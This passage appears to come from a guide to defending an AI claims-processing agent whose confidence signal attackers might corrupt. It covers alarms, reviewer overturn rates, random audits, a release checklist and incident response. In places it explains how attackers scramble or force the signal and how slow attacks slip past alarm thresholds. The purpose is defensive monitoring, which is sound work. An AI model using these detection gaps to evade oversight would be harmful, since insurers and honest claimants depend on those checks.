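Certifying a rule on a sample assumes that later questions come independently from the same distribution. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Dong and colleagues certified rules on one set of questions and used them on another. The share of lost questions exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 such changes, both for a learned stopping rule and for a fixed limit on tokens. With one model, rules certified on school maths lost about 22% of harder maths problems. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average loss back under 5% in every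 case.

No attacker caused those changes, but a fraudster can cause one deliberately by submitting the kind of claim on which stopping early leads to errors, and can change tactics again after the insurer recalibrates. The certificate also limits only an average and doesn't guarantee any particular answer. For claims above $5,000, the insurer could let the model finish.

An operator can't tell from ordinary logs when the guarantee has failed, because a system that stops early never produces the answer it would have reached by continuing. Dong and colleagues conclude that the operator has to audit a sample of cases with known answers and let the model finish reasoning on them.

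### Alarms and random audits

The insurer's agent defers 1,000 of 10,000 claims on an average day. If claims are independent, the standard deviation of that number is:

√(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30

An alarm at 1,090 is three standard deviations above the average, so chance alone would set it off about once in two years. An extra 600 deferrals would set it off immediately. A second alarm, set off when deferrals fall to 910, would catch a mass attack that raises confidence.

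An attacker who adds a steady 50 deferrals a day raises the average to 1,050, but the alarm sounds on only about 9% of days. A seven-day average is much more sensitive. Its standard deviation is about 11, so a rise of 50 would be easy to detect.

But real claims aren't independent, since one storm can produce hundreds of similar ones. If the true standard deviation is 100, an alarm set at 1,090 would sound on 18% of ordinary days. To make false alarms rare, the insurer would have to raise the threshold to 1,300. Detecting 50 extra deferrals a day at three standard deviations would then take about 36 days of averaging. The insurer should set its alarms from its own records instead of the formula.

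Another useful measure is how often reviewers overturn the agent's decisions. On an ordinary day, they overturn 300 of the 1,000 deferred decisions, or 30%. If someone scrambles the ranking, the rate falls to about 5% on the first day, while the number of deferrals stays the same. Sending reviewers another 1,000 decisions that the agent got right would halve the rate to 15%, provided the reviewers still work carefully.

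None of these measures can detect an individual fraudulent approval. Someone has to review confident decisions to find one, so the insurer still needs random audits.

If the insurer audits 100 of the 8,800 confident decisions on claims of up to $5,000, each has a 1.1% chance of selection. With five tampered claims a day, auditors would see at least one on about one day in 18. The insurer can improve these odds by making the chance of an audit proportional to the amount. If payments average $1,000, a false claim for $4,900 has a 5.6% chance of an audit, and auditors would see at least one of the five on about one day in four. They may not recognise a false claim when they see it, so some audits should include a call to the garage or a visit.

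The audits also measure the error rate among confident decisions. Normally about 2.2% of these decisions are wrong, so a week of 700 audits drawn uniformly at random should find about 16 mistakes. After a scrambling attack, the same number of audits would find about 35. If the insurer draws audits by amount, it has to correct for this before comparing the rates.

The draw should happen after the agent has decided and use random numbers that neither the agent nor the claimants can see. The auditor should not see the agent's confidence, because it might influence the verdict. The insurer should also mix known false claims into the reviewers' and auditors' work to measure how many they catch.

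### Release checklist

Before release, the team should be able to answer yes to each of these:

1. Does the inventory cover every decision that a confidence signal or quality score affects, and does each decision have a named owner?
2. Did the attack tests use the version, threshold and kind of cases that the live system will have?
3. Has the team forced the signal to 1 for every case, then to 0, then to random values, and accepted the resulting losses, costs and delays?
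4. Do the fixed rules run in ordinary code that no confidence value can switch off?
5. Do cases beyond a cap wait, instead of taking effect without review?
6. Can the reviewers handle the extra cases from every fixed rule and audit, with room to spare for a flood?
7. Has the team measured how many known false cases the reviewers catch, both early and late in a shift?
8. Do the alarms cover high and low deferral counts, reviewers' overturn rate, and unusual patterns for one user, group or source?
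9. Are the labelled cases behind the threshold safe from anyone who gains by changing it?
10. Has the team practised running the system without the signal?

The third test takes little effort and doesn't require the team to find a working attack. Forcing the signal to 1 shows what a fraudster could get by always driving it to its maximum, and forcing it to 0 shows what a fully successful flood would do.

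### When a signal turns out to be corrupted

The order of the response matters because some repairs destroy evidence or make the attack permanent.

1. Take away the signal's authority. The insurer's reviewers take the largest claims, up to 1,500 a day, the agent pays small ones within their yearly cap, and the rest wait.
2. Stop payments that have not yet left, starting with the largest.
3. Save the inputs, scores, model version, thresholds and logs before anyone changes them.
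4. Find how the attacker got in, and close that route by removing the web page, suspending the account, restricting the reward log or going back to an earlier model.
5. Review past decisions that the corrupted signal could have affected, including refusals and delays, and put right any harm to honest claimants.
6. Recalibrate only on cases from before the attack or cases that people have checked independently. Recalibrating earlier could build the attacker's false evidence into the new threshold.
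7. Repeat the attack that succeeded, along with variations on it, against the repaired system.
8. Give the signal back its authority in stages, starting with small claims, and audit more of them than usual until the error rate has stayed normal for several weeks.
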